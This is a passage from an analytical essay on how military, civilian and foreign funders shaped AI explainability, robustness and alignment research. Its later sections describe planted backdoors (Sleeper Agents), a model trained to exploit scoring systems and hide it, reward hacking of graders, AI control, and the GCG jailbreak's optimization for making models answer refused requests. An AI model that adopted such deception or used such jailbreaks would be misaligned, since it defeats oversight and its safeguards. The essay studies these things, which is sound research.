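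They tried the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. Their first distance measure did not adjust for how much each feature varies, and one explanation it produced included a grade-point average of 8.4. Other explanations set race to 0.3 or −0.4, although the data used only 0 for white and 1 for Black. After they corrected both faults, the explanation for one Black student was that the predicted score would have been average if the exam score had been 33.5 and the student had been white.

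Students cannot act on that explanation, but it is evidence that the model's prediction depended on race. However, an explanation that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of many ways to change the result.

Wachter and colleagues point out that finding the smallest change to an input that alters a model's answer is almost the same calculation attackers use to create adversarial examples. A useful explanation must also describe a person who could exist. For photographs, the smallest change is usually a faint pattern that means nothing to a viewer, so the method suits loan forms much better than images.

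### The court's answer

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled much of the legal dispute in February 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's credit standing insufficient. The customer was entitled to an explanation that would let them understand and challenge the decision, according to the CJEU's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

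The Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* summarizes the company's duty as explaining the procedure and principles, with a closed hearing if trade secrets are at stake. The company does not have to hand over its algorithm. The court added that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is very close to a counterfactual explanation, which began as a voluntary alternative to a legal right and is now one plausible way to satisfy it.

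### From ethics guidelines to the AI Act

In April 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission, the EU's executive body, published voluntary ethics guidelines with seven requirements for "trustworthy AI". One was transparency, which included explainability. Another was "technical robustness and safety", which included accuracy and resistance to attack. The other five were human oversight, privacy, fairness, accountability, and the well-being of society and the environment.

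The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, made several of these requirements binding for "high-risk" systems, which include software for assessing people's credit. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organizations that use them, such as banks, to interpret their output. Article 86, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, separately gives credit applicants a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision.

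Article 86 covers decisions based on a system's output even if a person makes the final choice, whereas the GDPR's rule covers decisions that software makes alone. But Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. It may therefore have limited practical effect, according to a commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program on algorithms and society.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and to resist attacks such as data poisoning and adversarial examples. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), which compares the law's terms with those of machine learning research, makes a similar distinction between natural and deliberate changes. DARPA's GARD program and NSF's call on safe learning systems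 each excluded one of the two, but a company that sells a high-risk system in Europe will have to deal with both.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no numerical targets for robustness. It requires an "appropriate" level, and the Commission is supposed to encourage others to develop benchmarks. A developer whose model keeps 60 percent of its accuracy under attack cannot tell from this whether that is enough. Companies expected technical standards to answer such questions, but according to the European Commission, Europe's standards bodies missed their August 2025 deadline, which jeopardized the planned start of the high-risk rules.

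The EU then postponed those rules. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before most of the rules were due to apply, according to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin. The table shows the current dates.

| Duty | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 15, stand-alone systems such as credit scoring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
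| Articles 13 and 15, AI built into regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026, for systems already on the market |

It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. The amended timetable, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, postpones the chapter that defines high-risk systems and sets their requirements. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it seems to have formally applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not yet apply to credit scoring. Until December 2027, an applicant refused credit is probably better off relying on the GDPR and the 2025 ruling.

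### The guidelines' wording in research calls

The Commission runs the EU's research programs as well as proposing its laws, and its funding calls soon used the vocabulary of the 2019 guidelines. A 2021 Horizon Europe call was titled "Verifiable robustness, energy efficiency and transparency for Trustworthy AI". Robustness, energy efficiency and transparency all come from the guidelines, and the call added the harder problem of proving robustness.

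Much of this money went to large networks. Horizon 2020, the predecessor of Horizon Europe, spent about €50 million in 2020 on four networks of AI research centers and a project to coordinate them. Linköping University in Sweden led one of the networks, TAILOR, which had about €12 million and more than 50 partners. Its researchers worked on combining learning with logical reasoning, and one part of their work covered explainability, safety and robustness, fairness, accountability, privacy and sustainability, which is almost the same list as in the guidelines.

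ELSA, the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, began in 2022 under Horizon Europe. CISPA, a German center for information security, led its 26 founding members, and the EU contributed about €7 million. ELSA's research focused on guaranteeing robustness, learning from private data, and keeping humans in control of decisions, which correspond closely to three of the seven requirements for trustworthy AI. Like Horizon Europe as a whole, ELSA was limited to civilian research.

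These sums are small once divided among the partners. TAILOR's €12 million comes to about €240,000 per partner if split equally among 50, enough to employ one researcher for three or four years. DARPA planned to pay each main Explainable AI team roughly three times that amount or more every year. A European network can connect many groups and train students across several countries, but it gives each group much less money to work on a single difficult problem.

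TAILOR began before the Commission proposed the AI Act, and ELSA began before the EU adopted it, so the Act alone does not explain the research. The 2019 guidelines influenced both the research calls and the law. The networks did much of their work before anybody had decided what "appropriate" robustness means, and the EU's delay gives standards bodies more time to use the results.

### Britain's program on trustworthy autonomous systems

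Britain's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems program resembled the European networks. UK Research and Innovation started it in 2020 with £33 million for research on machines that act with some independence, such as self-driving cars, drones and care robots. The University of Southampton led a central hub, and groups elsewhere, called nodes, each studied one topic, such as verifiability, resilience, security, trust or regulation.

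The program brought engineers together with lawyers and psychologists, because a drone can be reliable even if the public has no good reason to trust its operator. It mainly dealt with known types of machines in familiar settings such as roads and hospitals. Southampton also leads its broader successor, Responsible AI UK, which received £31 million in 2023.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body founded in 2023 to study the risks of advanced AI. In *Our priority research areas*, it asks how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try to, which safety researchers call control, and how to design systems that do not try, which is alignment in the strict sense.

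The institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million and later increased its funding to £27 million. Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The British fund was therefore large for alignment research, though smaller than the program on autonomous systems.

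More than 800 applicants from 42 countries competed, and 60 won grants in February 2026, a success rate of about 7 percent. UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes three of them:

- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying a training method that behaves like a ball rolling without friction. Its path follows a known probability distribution, which might let developers predict what kind of model training will produce.
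- Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are applying the theory of incentives to AI. One of their topics is how to influence an AI system's behavior by controlling what it remembers.
- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.

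None of these projects would have fitted easily into a call about loan decisions or taxiing aircraft. The Stanford project, for example, is about which of many possible models training will produce. This matters most if some of those models have unintended goals that tests would miss.

The partners include the AI developers Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The developers' involvement raises the same concern as Amazon's role in NSF's fairness program. The institute's expert reviewers and moderation board offer some protection, as does the number of funders.

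The fund's future is uncertain. When the UK AI Security Institute announced the grants, it said it would open another round in the summer. It now says on the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar program is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. The institute also has a smaller Challenge Fund, with grants of up to £200,000, for which it asks applicants to propose research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding".

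### Safeguarded AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Britain set up in 2023 partly on DARPA's model, has committed £59 million to a program called Safeguarded AI. The original plan was to let a powerful AI system design a controller for something like an electricity grid without requiring anyone to trust the AI. It had four steps:

1. People write a mathematical model of the grid, including what could go wrong.
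2. They state a safety requirement, such as a maximum probability of a blackout.
3. The AI produces a controller and a proof that the controller meets the requirement in the model.
4. A small, well-tested program checks the proof.

ARIA's *Funded projects* lists mostly university teams working on the mathematics. One team, at the University of Birmingham, studies supermartingale certificates, a way to prove that a random process will probably stay safe. A certificate is a function *V* that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and does not rise on average from one step to the next. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then no higher than the value of *V* in the starting state.

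Suppose a grid's power reserve rises by one unit each minute with probability 2/3 and falls by one with probability 1/3, and a blackout occurs at zero. The function V(n) = (1/2)ⁿ, where *n* is the current reserve, works as a certificate because its average after one step is

2/3 × (1/2)ⁿ⁺¹ + 1/3 × (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹ = (1/2)ⁿ

If the grid starts with ten units, the probability that it ever has a blackout is at most (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1 percent. The checker has to confirm only this one-step calculation, even though the guarantee covers all future time. But the guarantee depends on the model of the grid. If the reserve actually falls with probability 0.4, the risk is (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7 percent, and checking the proof would not reveal the error.

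ARIA has since changed the program substantially. In November 2025 it canceled an £18 million competition to set up a team to develop the machine learning part, shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, then the program's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI had advanced faster than expected and that many of the capabilities would therefore probably "come online soon by default". ARIA decided that companies would do the work anyway. Few funders stop a project for that reason before they have spent the money, though the decision was hard on the applicants.

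ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as grids and supply chains. According to the program's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, the plan had relied on the hypothesis that companies might not make the most dangerous AI openly available, and events had disproved it. A safe way to use powerful AI does little to reduce risk if anyone can use the same AI without safeguards.

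Under its new director, Nora Ammann, the program now builds open-source tools that let groups of AI agents write software and prove it correct, mainly for cybersecurity. A call for teams to build and verify security-critical components was still open in September 2026. Verified software would be harder for AI-assisted attackers to break into, but verifying software is far from establishing what an AI system is trying to do.

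### China's plan for explainable and generalizable AI

The National Natural Science Foundation of China has run a major research plan on "explainable and generalizable next-generation AI methods" since 2021. The plan's latest guide for applicants, *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2026年度项目指南* (2026), starts from three weaknesses of deep learning: poor robustness, poor explainability and heavy dependence on data. It also states the aim of supporting a dominant position for China in international scientific competition.

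One of the plan's three central research questions is why deep learning works. Researchers are to develop theories of how well a network can approximate a given pattern, how much worse it will do on new data than on its training data, and whether training will reach a good solution. A good theory would predict, for example, that a network that is right on 99 percent of its training images will be right on only 80 percent of new ones.

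Another question is how to combine learning with explicit rules, so that models are accurate and explainable without needing large amounts of labeled data. DARPA's ANSR program takes a similar approach. The last question, about uses of AI in science, has greatly influenced the projects. The *Notice on the Release of the “Guide to the 2023 Annual Projects”* (2023) prominently featured medicine, biology, physics, materials science and mathematics. The *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* added large generative models and brain-inspired AI.

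"Explainable" therefore means something different here than in European law. A theory of why training succeeds may help a mathematician or a chip designer, but it would not explain why a bank refused someone a loan. Like European law, China's 2021 privacy law lets people ask for an explanation of automated decisions that greatly affect them, but the research plan's stated aims do not mention this right.

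The foundation's individual grants are modest. Its major research plans typically combine exploratory grants of less than 1 million yuan with larger ones of about 3 million yuan (roughly $400,000) over several years. For 2026, it is offering larger grants to teams that already have good results and links to industry, which favors groups it has funded before.

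## Which problems the funders' motives selected

DARPA, European lawmakers and China's science foundation all wanted "explainable" AI, but meant different things by it. The meaning of "robust" varies just as much, so a program's title is a poor guide to how close its research came to alignment. It is more useful to ask who causes the harm, who needs to understand the model, what kind of system the researchers test, and whether anyone can write the goal down in advance.

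Alignment research studies harm caused by the model itself, and the people who most need to understand the model are its developers. The research is concerned with general agents, which can take on many kinds of tasks and act on their own. Nobody can write down everything a company wants from such an agent, so the agent must learn much of its goal from examples and feedback, and it may learn the wrong one. The table compares the main programs with alignment.

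| Program | Who causes the harm | Who needs to understand the model | What researchers test | Where the goal comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, for comparison | The model | Its developers | General agents | Learned, because nobody can state it fully |
| Explainable AI | The model, through ordinary errors | The analyst or operator | Classifiers and simulated agents | Labels and rewards set in advance |
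| GARD | An attacker | Nobody in particular | Classifiers and object detectors | Correct labels |
| TrojAI | Someone who tampered with the model | The buyer | Mostly classifiers, later some language models | The behavior of a clean model |
| Assured Autonomy | The model, in unfamiliar conditions | Engineers and certifiers | Vehicles | Written safety requirements |
| SABER | An enemy, played by a red team | The test team | Military vehicles and drones | The assigned mission |
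| Fairness in AI | The model and its data | The people affected | Decision software | Competing definitions of fairness |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | The model | Its developers | Mostly robots and control systems | Written safety properties |
| AI Forge | The model and attackers | Operators and auditors | General agents | Partly learned from the operator's intent |
| EU law and research networks | Errors, bias and attackers | Citizens and the organizations that use AI | High-risk systems such as credit scoring | Broadly worded legal requirements |
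| Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (UK) | The model and its operator | The public and regulators | Cars, drones and care robots | Mostly written requirements |
| Safeguarded AI (UK), original plan | A powerful AI that nobody trusts | The people who write the requirements | Controllers that the AI designs | A mathematical specification |
| Alignment Project (UK) | The model | Its developers | Training methods and general systems | Learned |
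| China's research plan | The model, through ordinary errors | Researchers | Neural networks, often for science | Labels and explicit rules |

The closest matches are the Alignment Project, which opened in 2025, and AI Forge, which opened in 2026. NSF's call for safe learning systems included unintended objectives, but most of the first projects funded under it started from a written safety property.

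### Attackers and loopholes

Defenses against an adversary are easier to test because an evaluator can act as the adversary. In TrojAI, NIST planted the trojans, so it knew which models had them. It is much harder to set up a fair test for a goal that nobody intended a model to have.

In the Open Source Initiative's *How to secure AI systems*, Bruce Draper, GARD's second manager, described the limits of his program's responsibility. He said OpenAI had worried about how people might use a system that worked correctly, whereas GARD dealt with adversaries who stop a system from doing what it should. Alignment failures fit neither description, because the system does something its developers did not intend and no adversary is involved.

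The two problems still share some mathematics. Suppose a company trains an agent with an automatic grader that wrongly gives full marks to one worthless answer in ten million. A tester who tries a million random answers has just under a 10 percent chance of finding such an answer. But training searches for high marks, so it may find one if small changes to the agent's answers lead step by step toward it, much as a gradient-based attack finds an adversarial example.

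In this case, the agent is the attacker and the grader is its target. Research on classifiers that withstand attack could therefore help developers build graders that are harder to exploit. It applies only partly, because many of GARD's defenses assume a limit on what the attacker can change, such as a patch of a certain size. An agent that can write any answer has no such limit.

### Operators and developers

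Gunning told bidders that the main aim of the Explainable AI program was to explain models to end users. He ruled out research done only for its own sake on related topics, such as how people model each other's minds. An analyst needs to understand the recommendation in front of her, but a developer checking a model for an unintended goal also needs to know about parts of it that haven't yet affected any decision.

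For example, an agent might handle complaints well until it gains permission to delete them. Explanations of its earlier decisions could all be accurate without showing that its behavior would change. Alignment researchers therefore often try to map a model's internal workings instead of explaining one output at a time.

The Explainable AI program focused on operators, but it also funded some work that was more useful to developers than to analysts. For example, the inventors of network dissection, which labels a network's internal units, received money from the program to extend it.

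### Classifiers and written goals

Classifiers suit research programs with numerical targets because each input has a correct answer. GARD's main formula requires a measure of accuracy, which is hard to define for an agent that writes software or negotiates with suppliers. DARPA allowed GARD's teams to study systems with "substantial levels of autonomy", but required every team to work on still images.

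The available technology also affected which problems were studied. In 2019, IARPA could not have tested today's agents, and outsiders could inspect few large language models. According to Reese and colleagues, TrojAI could begin work on such models only after Meta released LLaMA in February 2023.

Most funders also assumed that someone could state what the system should do. This assumption is reasonable for an image classifier and often for a vehicle, but not for a general agent.

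### Evidence of a military motive

Pentagon policy supports the idea that funders chose research problems based on military needs. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09*, required controls "readily understandable to trained operators" almost four years before DARPA invited proposals on explaining AI to analysts and test operators.

The directive also listed possible causes of failure, including supply chain problems, jamming, spoofing and decoys, as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. GARD studied a form of spoofing, and TrojAI studied supply chain sabotage, though IARPA serves the intelligence agencies and did not need a weapons policy to justify its program.

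Later documents cannot have influenced the original calls. The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, after DARPA and IARPA had issued the calls for Explainable AI, Assured Autonomy, GARD and TrojAI. Under the principles, AI must be:

- **Responsible:** people use judgment and remain accountable.
- **Equitable:** the department tries to minimize unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its methods and data.
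- **Reliable:** each system has "explicit, well-defined uses" and undergoes testing for them.
- **Governable:** people can switch off a system that shows unintended behavior.

In January 2023, the Department of Defense updated the weapons directive to require technologies that are "explainable by relevant personnel". In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), Paul Scharre, who had led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, connected this addition to the ethical principles and the rise of deep learning. DARPA's Explainable AI program had ended two years before the update.

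The policy also covered problems that the early programs mostly did not address. Under the 2023 directive, an autonomous weapon must stay within limits of time and place that match its commander's intentions, or else stop or get further input from its operator. A weapon's failure to follow its commander's intentions is both a military problem and an alignment problem. The Pentagon had good reason to fund research on it, but no major program in the table made it a central topic before AI Forge.

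GARD's exclusions are also hard to explain by military needs alone. A purely military program would probably have included military datasets, and probably general noise too, since the 2012 directive listed unexpected battlefield conditions among the causes of failure. DARPA excluded both, as well as agent models and AI strategy, which it called "broad problems in themselves". These exclusions made the program narrow enough to complete and measure in four years, so DARPA's way of organizing research also influenced which problems it funded.

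### The role of program managers

University researchers working inside the agencies had considerable influence. Hava Siegelmann, who started GARD, was a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and studied computing inspired by biology. The GARD call suggested learning from immune systems and from the way bacteria and viruses interact. It also let teams add an extra sensor, a camera system modeled on the nervous system. These suggestions fit Siegelmann's research better than any obvious military requirement.

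Draper came to DARPA from Colorado State University, where he had worked on computer vision and machine learning, the field where the first papers on adversarial examples appeared. He recalled that when he arrived and considered what needed defending, he recognized this as a good candidate. He served a fixed term and planned to return to academia.

DARPA also consulted researchers before it wrote the Explainable AI call. The program's managers later recalled spending a year surveying people in the field and analyzing possible strategies. But not all the managers were academics. Gunning had worked at Facebook and the Palo Alto Research Center between periods at DARPA, and his successor, Matt Turek, came from the software company Kitware.

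Draper's examples show how broadly a defense agency can interpret its mission. He worried that an enemy could paralyze a city by making privately owned self-driving cars crash, without attacking any military target. He also mentioned criminals who had fooled a company's AI-based malware detector. If defense includes protecting cars and commercial software, a military motive rules out very few topics in AI security.

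### Comparing military and civilian funders

NSF, a civilian funder, excluded the attacks that GARD and TrojAI concentrated on, and under European law, many explanations go to citizens instead of operators. Military motives therefore probably affected whom researchers treated as the source of harm and who was supposed to understand the model.

The funders' motives explain much less about which kinds of systems researchers tested or why goals were written in advance. Civilian programs in the United States and Europe also concentrated on classifiers, vehicles and other systems with defined tasks. The technology of the time and the need for measurable results explain these choices better, since they affected all the funders.

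Fear of a superintelligent machine did not drive the Explainable AI program. Its managers recalled that when they began planning in 2015, the popular press was full of speculation about superintelligence and an "AI apocalypse". In their 2021 retrospective, they wrote that the apocalypse had faded "from an imminent danger to a distant curiosity", which they presented as part of a more accurate understanding of AI.

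By 2026 DARPA was asking universities to study closely related risks, including what its AI Forge guide calls "internal misalignment". The motive was still military. The armed forces now wanted to use general agents, and an agent that misunderstands its orders is a practical problem for them.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) made the new priorities official in June by directing agencies to prioritize research on AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defined steerability as the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to a definition of alignment. It also ordered another update of the weapons directive within 90 days.

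Under the memorandum, no company may be able to disable or substantially change an AI system that the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Developers and users can disagree about what a model should do. If a company trains a model to refuse certain orders that the military wants it to obey, research on steerability could be used to remove the refusals.

### From network dissection to language models

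Alignment researchers adopted several ideas from this field, and citations and acknowledgments help show which ones came from the programs. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert discussed the network dissection experiment, in which single units were easier to interpret than random combinations of units. Olah later co-founded the AI company Anthropic and led its interpretability research. But *Feature Visualization* cites the original network dissection paper, which had no funding from the Explainable AI program.

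*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), a later paper by Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues, has a clearer connection. It acknowledges both an Explainable AI contract and an alignment grant from Open Philanthropy. Bau had earlier helped invent network dissection.

They wanted to find where a language model stores a fact, such as the Space Needle's location in Seattle. Their method, causal tracing, has three steps:

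1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and record its internal activity.
2. Run it again, but add noise to its representation of "Space Needle" so that it no longer confidently answers "Seattle".
3. Repeat the noisy run many times, each time restoring one piece of the original activity, and measure how much of the model's confidence in "Seattle" returns.

Suppose the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 80 percent in the normal run and 10 percent in the noisy one. If restoring one piece of activity in the noisy run raises the probability to 50 percent, that piece has an effect of 40 percentage points. Unlike a network dissection score, this effect is evidence that the activity helps cause the model's answer.

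Causal tracing identifies layers that carry information about a fact, but Peter Hase and colleagues reported in 2023 that these layers are a poor guide to which ones a developer should edit to change the fact.

Interpretability researchers have also moved away from labeling individual units, because one unit in a language model may respond to several unrelated things. Many now use sparse autoencoders to look for meaningful combinations of units. They still share network dissection's aim of matching a model's internal activity to concepts that people understand.

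### Planted backdoors as models of deception

TrojAI studied sabotage by outsiders, but a model with a backdoor is also a convenient stand-in for a deceptive one, because both behave well in tests and badly in some other situation. Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, used backdoored models this way in *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024).

Researchers trained language models to write safe computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied standard safety training, as a developer unaware of the hidden behavior might. According to Reese and colleagues, the backdoors survived further training on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which made the bad behavior harder to find.

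The experiment matters for alignment because a developer who saw the improved test results might conclude that the problem was gone. The researchers planted the deceptive behavior, so the experiment does not show that ordinary training produces deceptive models. A goal that develops gradually during training could be easier or harder to remove than a planted backdoor.

In a more encouraging follow-up, *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic compared a model's internal activity when it answered "yes" and "no" to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous. They used the difference as a probe, which almost perfectly separated the prompts that triggered bad behavior from those that did not. Unlike the probes in TrojAI's final report, it did not require examples with the real trigger. But the planted behavior may have been unusually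 easy to detect, so the result may not apply to deception that arises on its own.

Samuel Marks and colleagues extended the approach in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that score AI answers and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Only the three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective. The exercise resembles a TrojAI test round, except that the teams had to identify a hidden objective rather than estimate the probability that the model contained a trojan.

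Reese and colleagues trace backdoors in image classifiers to *BadNets*, a 2017 paper published two years before IARPA's call for TrojAI. TrojAI then expanded research on detecting them. Alignment research also influenced TrojAI, whose evaluators tried sparse autoencoders, a method alignment researchers had helped develop for language models.

### Attacks on language models

Research on adversarial examples carried over to language models more directly. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues searched for a string of text that would make a model answer requests it had learned to refuse. The attacker adds the string, *s*, to a harmful request, *q*, and solves this problem:

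minimize over s: −log P(y | q + s)

Here *y* is the beginning of a cooperative answer, such as "Sure, here is", and *P* is the probability that the model will write it. Raising the probability from 1 to 50 percent lowers the quantity to minimize from about 4.6 to 0.7. Once the model has begun a cooperative answer, it often continues it.

Since words cannot change gradually, Zou and colleagues used the model's gradients to estimate which substitutions in the string might help, tested several hundred, kept the best and repeated the process. TrojAI's trigger inversion for text solves a similar problem, but to find a trigger someone else planted.

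The resulting strings, which usually looked like nonsense, also worked on some commercial models whose weights the researchers did not have. This showed that a model that behaves well in ordinary conversations might still misbehave under a determined attack. The result is less informative about whether a model will pursue the wrong goal when nobody attacks it.

Zou and colleagues acknowledged funding from DARPA, the Army and NSF. The DARPA agreement's number dates it to 2015, four years before GARD, so the acknowledgment is evidence of defense support for the group but not of GARD's influence. The phrase "supported by DARPA" alone can therefore mislead readers about which program, if any, led to a result.

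By 2026, defense funders were borrowing methods from alignment researchers. In the AI Forge guide, DARPA suggests representation engineering and activation steering, which change a model's behavior by adjusting its internal activity. AI safety researchers developed much of both methods.

### Does the research mainly make AI and weapons more usable?

One objection to counting this work as safety research is that its sponsors wanted to use more AI. DARPA's position was that people would not make full use of AI until they trusted it not to fail, according to *DARPA Wants Artificial Intelligence To Explain Itself*, Nextgov's 2016 report on the Explainable AI call. In 2012, FAS reported that the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, wanted the department to "more aggressively use autonomy in military missions". The 2026 memorandum lists faster adoption as the first of its four policy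 aims.

Making each use of a system safer can increase total harm if the system is then used more. If a drone's software makes a dangerous error in 10 of every 1,000 missions, an air force that flies 1,000 missions a year will see about 10 such errors. If research reduces the rate to 2 in 1,000 and the air force responds by flying 10,000 missions a year, the number of dangerous errors rises to about 20.

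The main reply is that good evidence can also stop a system from being used. For example, the simulated tests of Boeing's taxiing software gave a regulator ample reason not to approve it. The weapons directive requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, and a bad result could affect those decisions.

That protection depends on how strict the officials are. Scharre notes that the 2023 directive weakened one requirement, so testing no longer has to "ensure" that weapons work as expected, but only "provide sufficient confidence" that they do. An agency under pressure to adopt AI quickly could interpret the new wording loosely.

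The objection is strongest against research that raises users' trust without improving their judgment. Explanations like those in Oregon State University's game study, which did not help people predict the agent's choices, might make an operator more confident but no better at deciding when to let the machine act. The objection is weaker against methods that find faults, especially if researchers publish the methods and civilians can use them.

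Some people object to any effort to make weapons more effective, and better evidence of reliability does not address their objection. A weapon that does exactly what its commander intends is well aligned with the commander, but this may not reassure anyone else.

### Do safety results track general capability?

A different objection is that research labeled as safety may measure little more than a model's capability. Richard Ren and colleagues tested this in *Safetywashing* (2024). For each of dozens of models, they combined scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety test matched their capability ranking.

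Scores on many safety tests correlated closely with general capability, including scores on a popular test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. A company could improve its scores just by training a larger model and present this as progress on safety. Public funding for such improvements might achieve little, since companies already have strong commercial reasons to make models more capable.

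The finding applies more to some kinds of robustness research than to others. Scores on fixed collections of difficult text tended to rise with capability, but resistance to attacks designed to break a particular model was much less closely tied to it. GARD was mainly about these designed attacks. Its baseline defense, adversarial training, made an object detector worse on ordinary photographs, so this kind of robustness was clearly not just a by-product of capability.

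The objection applies more strongly to the Explainable AI program. Its managers reported that training a system to explain itself could improve its performance. If so, a sponsor who mostly wants performance may fund this training without checking whether the explanations are accurate.

NSF had anticipated the problem a year before Ren and colleagues published their results. Its call for proposals on safe learning systems required applicants to show safety gains beyond those that follow from better accuracy. The rule is useful for any funder, though reviewers may find it hard to apply before the research has begun.

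A property can be important even if it correlates closely with capability. A medical system that gives fewer wrong answers is safer for patients, whatever caused the improvement. More capable models tend to understand instructions better, but they may also be better at recognizing tests and finding loopholes, so a correlation across the models of 2024 is not a reliable guide to much stronger ones. Conversely, a safety test that has no connection with capability may measure something that does not matter.

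## Whether the funding changed what universities studied

A program that picks a good problem still adds little if universities would have studied the problem anyway. No one can observe what universities would have studied since 2016 without DARPA and IARPA, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from the dates of early papers, funding acknowledgments, publication counts, and studies of research funding in other fields.

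### Early papers and the government calls

Researchers had published on all the main topics before an agency issued a call about them. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) coined the term "adversarial examples". *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, an explanation method that RISE's inventors later compared with their own. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei and colleagues, 2016) discussed unintended objectives, and *Reluplex* (Katz and colleagues, 2017) verified properties of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks.

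| Topic | Early paper | Government call | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | Szegedy and colleagues, December 2013 | GARD, February 2019 | 5 years, 2 months |
| Explaining any model's output | Ribeiro and colleagues, February 2016 | Explainable AI, August 2016 | 6 months |
| Verifying neural networks | *Reluplex*, February 2017 | Assured Autonomy, August 2017 | 6 months |
| Trojans | *BadNets*, August 2017 | TrojAI, May 2019 | 1 year, 9 months |
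| Unintended objectives | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, June 2016 | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, February 2023 | 6 years, 8 months |

Some of these papers already contained early versions of what the programs later paid for. Szegedy and colleagues found that an image designed to fool one network often fooled another, which makes a blind attack possible. They also tried a simple form of adversarial training, which GARD later used as its baseline defense. They mixed adversarial examples into the training data of a small network that read handwritten digits, and its error rate fell below 1.2 percent, compared with about 1.3 percent for the best ordinary method they cited.

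The paper that introduced LIME had likewise reported the kind of experiment that DARPA soon asked for. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, then showed its answers to 27 graduate students. Ten trusted it at first, but only three did after seeing the explanations. The number who suspected that it relied on the snow or the background rose from 12 to 25. The people DARPA invited to apply were therefore already familiar with its stated aim of "appropriate" trust.

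These dates show that the programs did not invent their topics, but not how many researchers would have kept working on them without the funding. A paper published shortly before a call for proposals is also weak evidence that the work began independently of the program, because DARPA consults researchers before it writes a call. The managers of the Explainable AI program began planning in 2015, so LIME appeared while they were still deciding what research to request.

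The growth of a field is more informative than its first paper. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) uses a map of science from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which groups papers by their citations. The groups on robustness contained almost no papers before 2014. They grew slowly from about 2015 and quickly from around 2017, two years before DARPA's call for GARD and IARPA's call for TrojAI.

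### Who paid for well-known papers

Defense money reached these topics before the named programs did. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot and colleagues (2015) acknowledged support from the Army Research Laboratory under a broad agreement on cybersecurity. The agreement's number dates it to fiscal 2013, which ended about three months before Szegedy and colleagues posted their paper, so the Army could not have signed it to study adversarial examples in deep networks.

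LIME's funding history is similar. The LIME paper credits two awards to the Office of Naval Research, both with numbers from 2013, although one number has the same Army prefix as Papernot's agreement. It also acknowledges support from TerraSwarm, a center sponsored by DARPA and the semiconductor industry to study networks of sensors and other devices. None of this money came from a program on explanation.

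The name "explainable AI" has military origins too. Michael van Lent and colleagues used it in 2004 for a system that explained the behavior of simulated soldiers in an Army training game.

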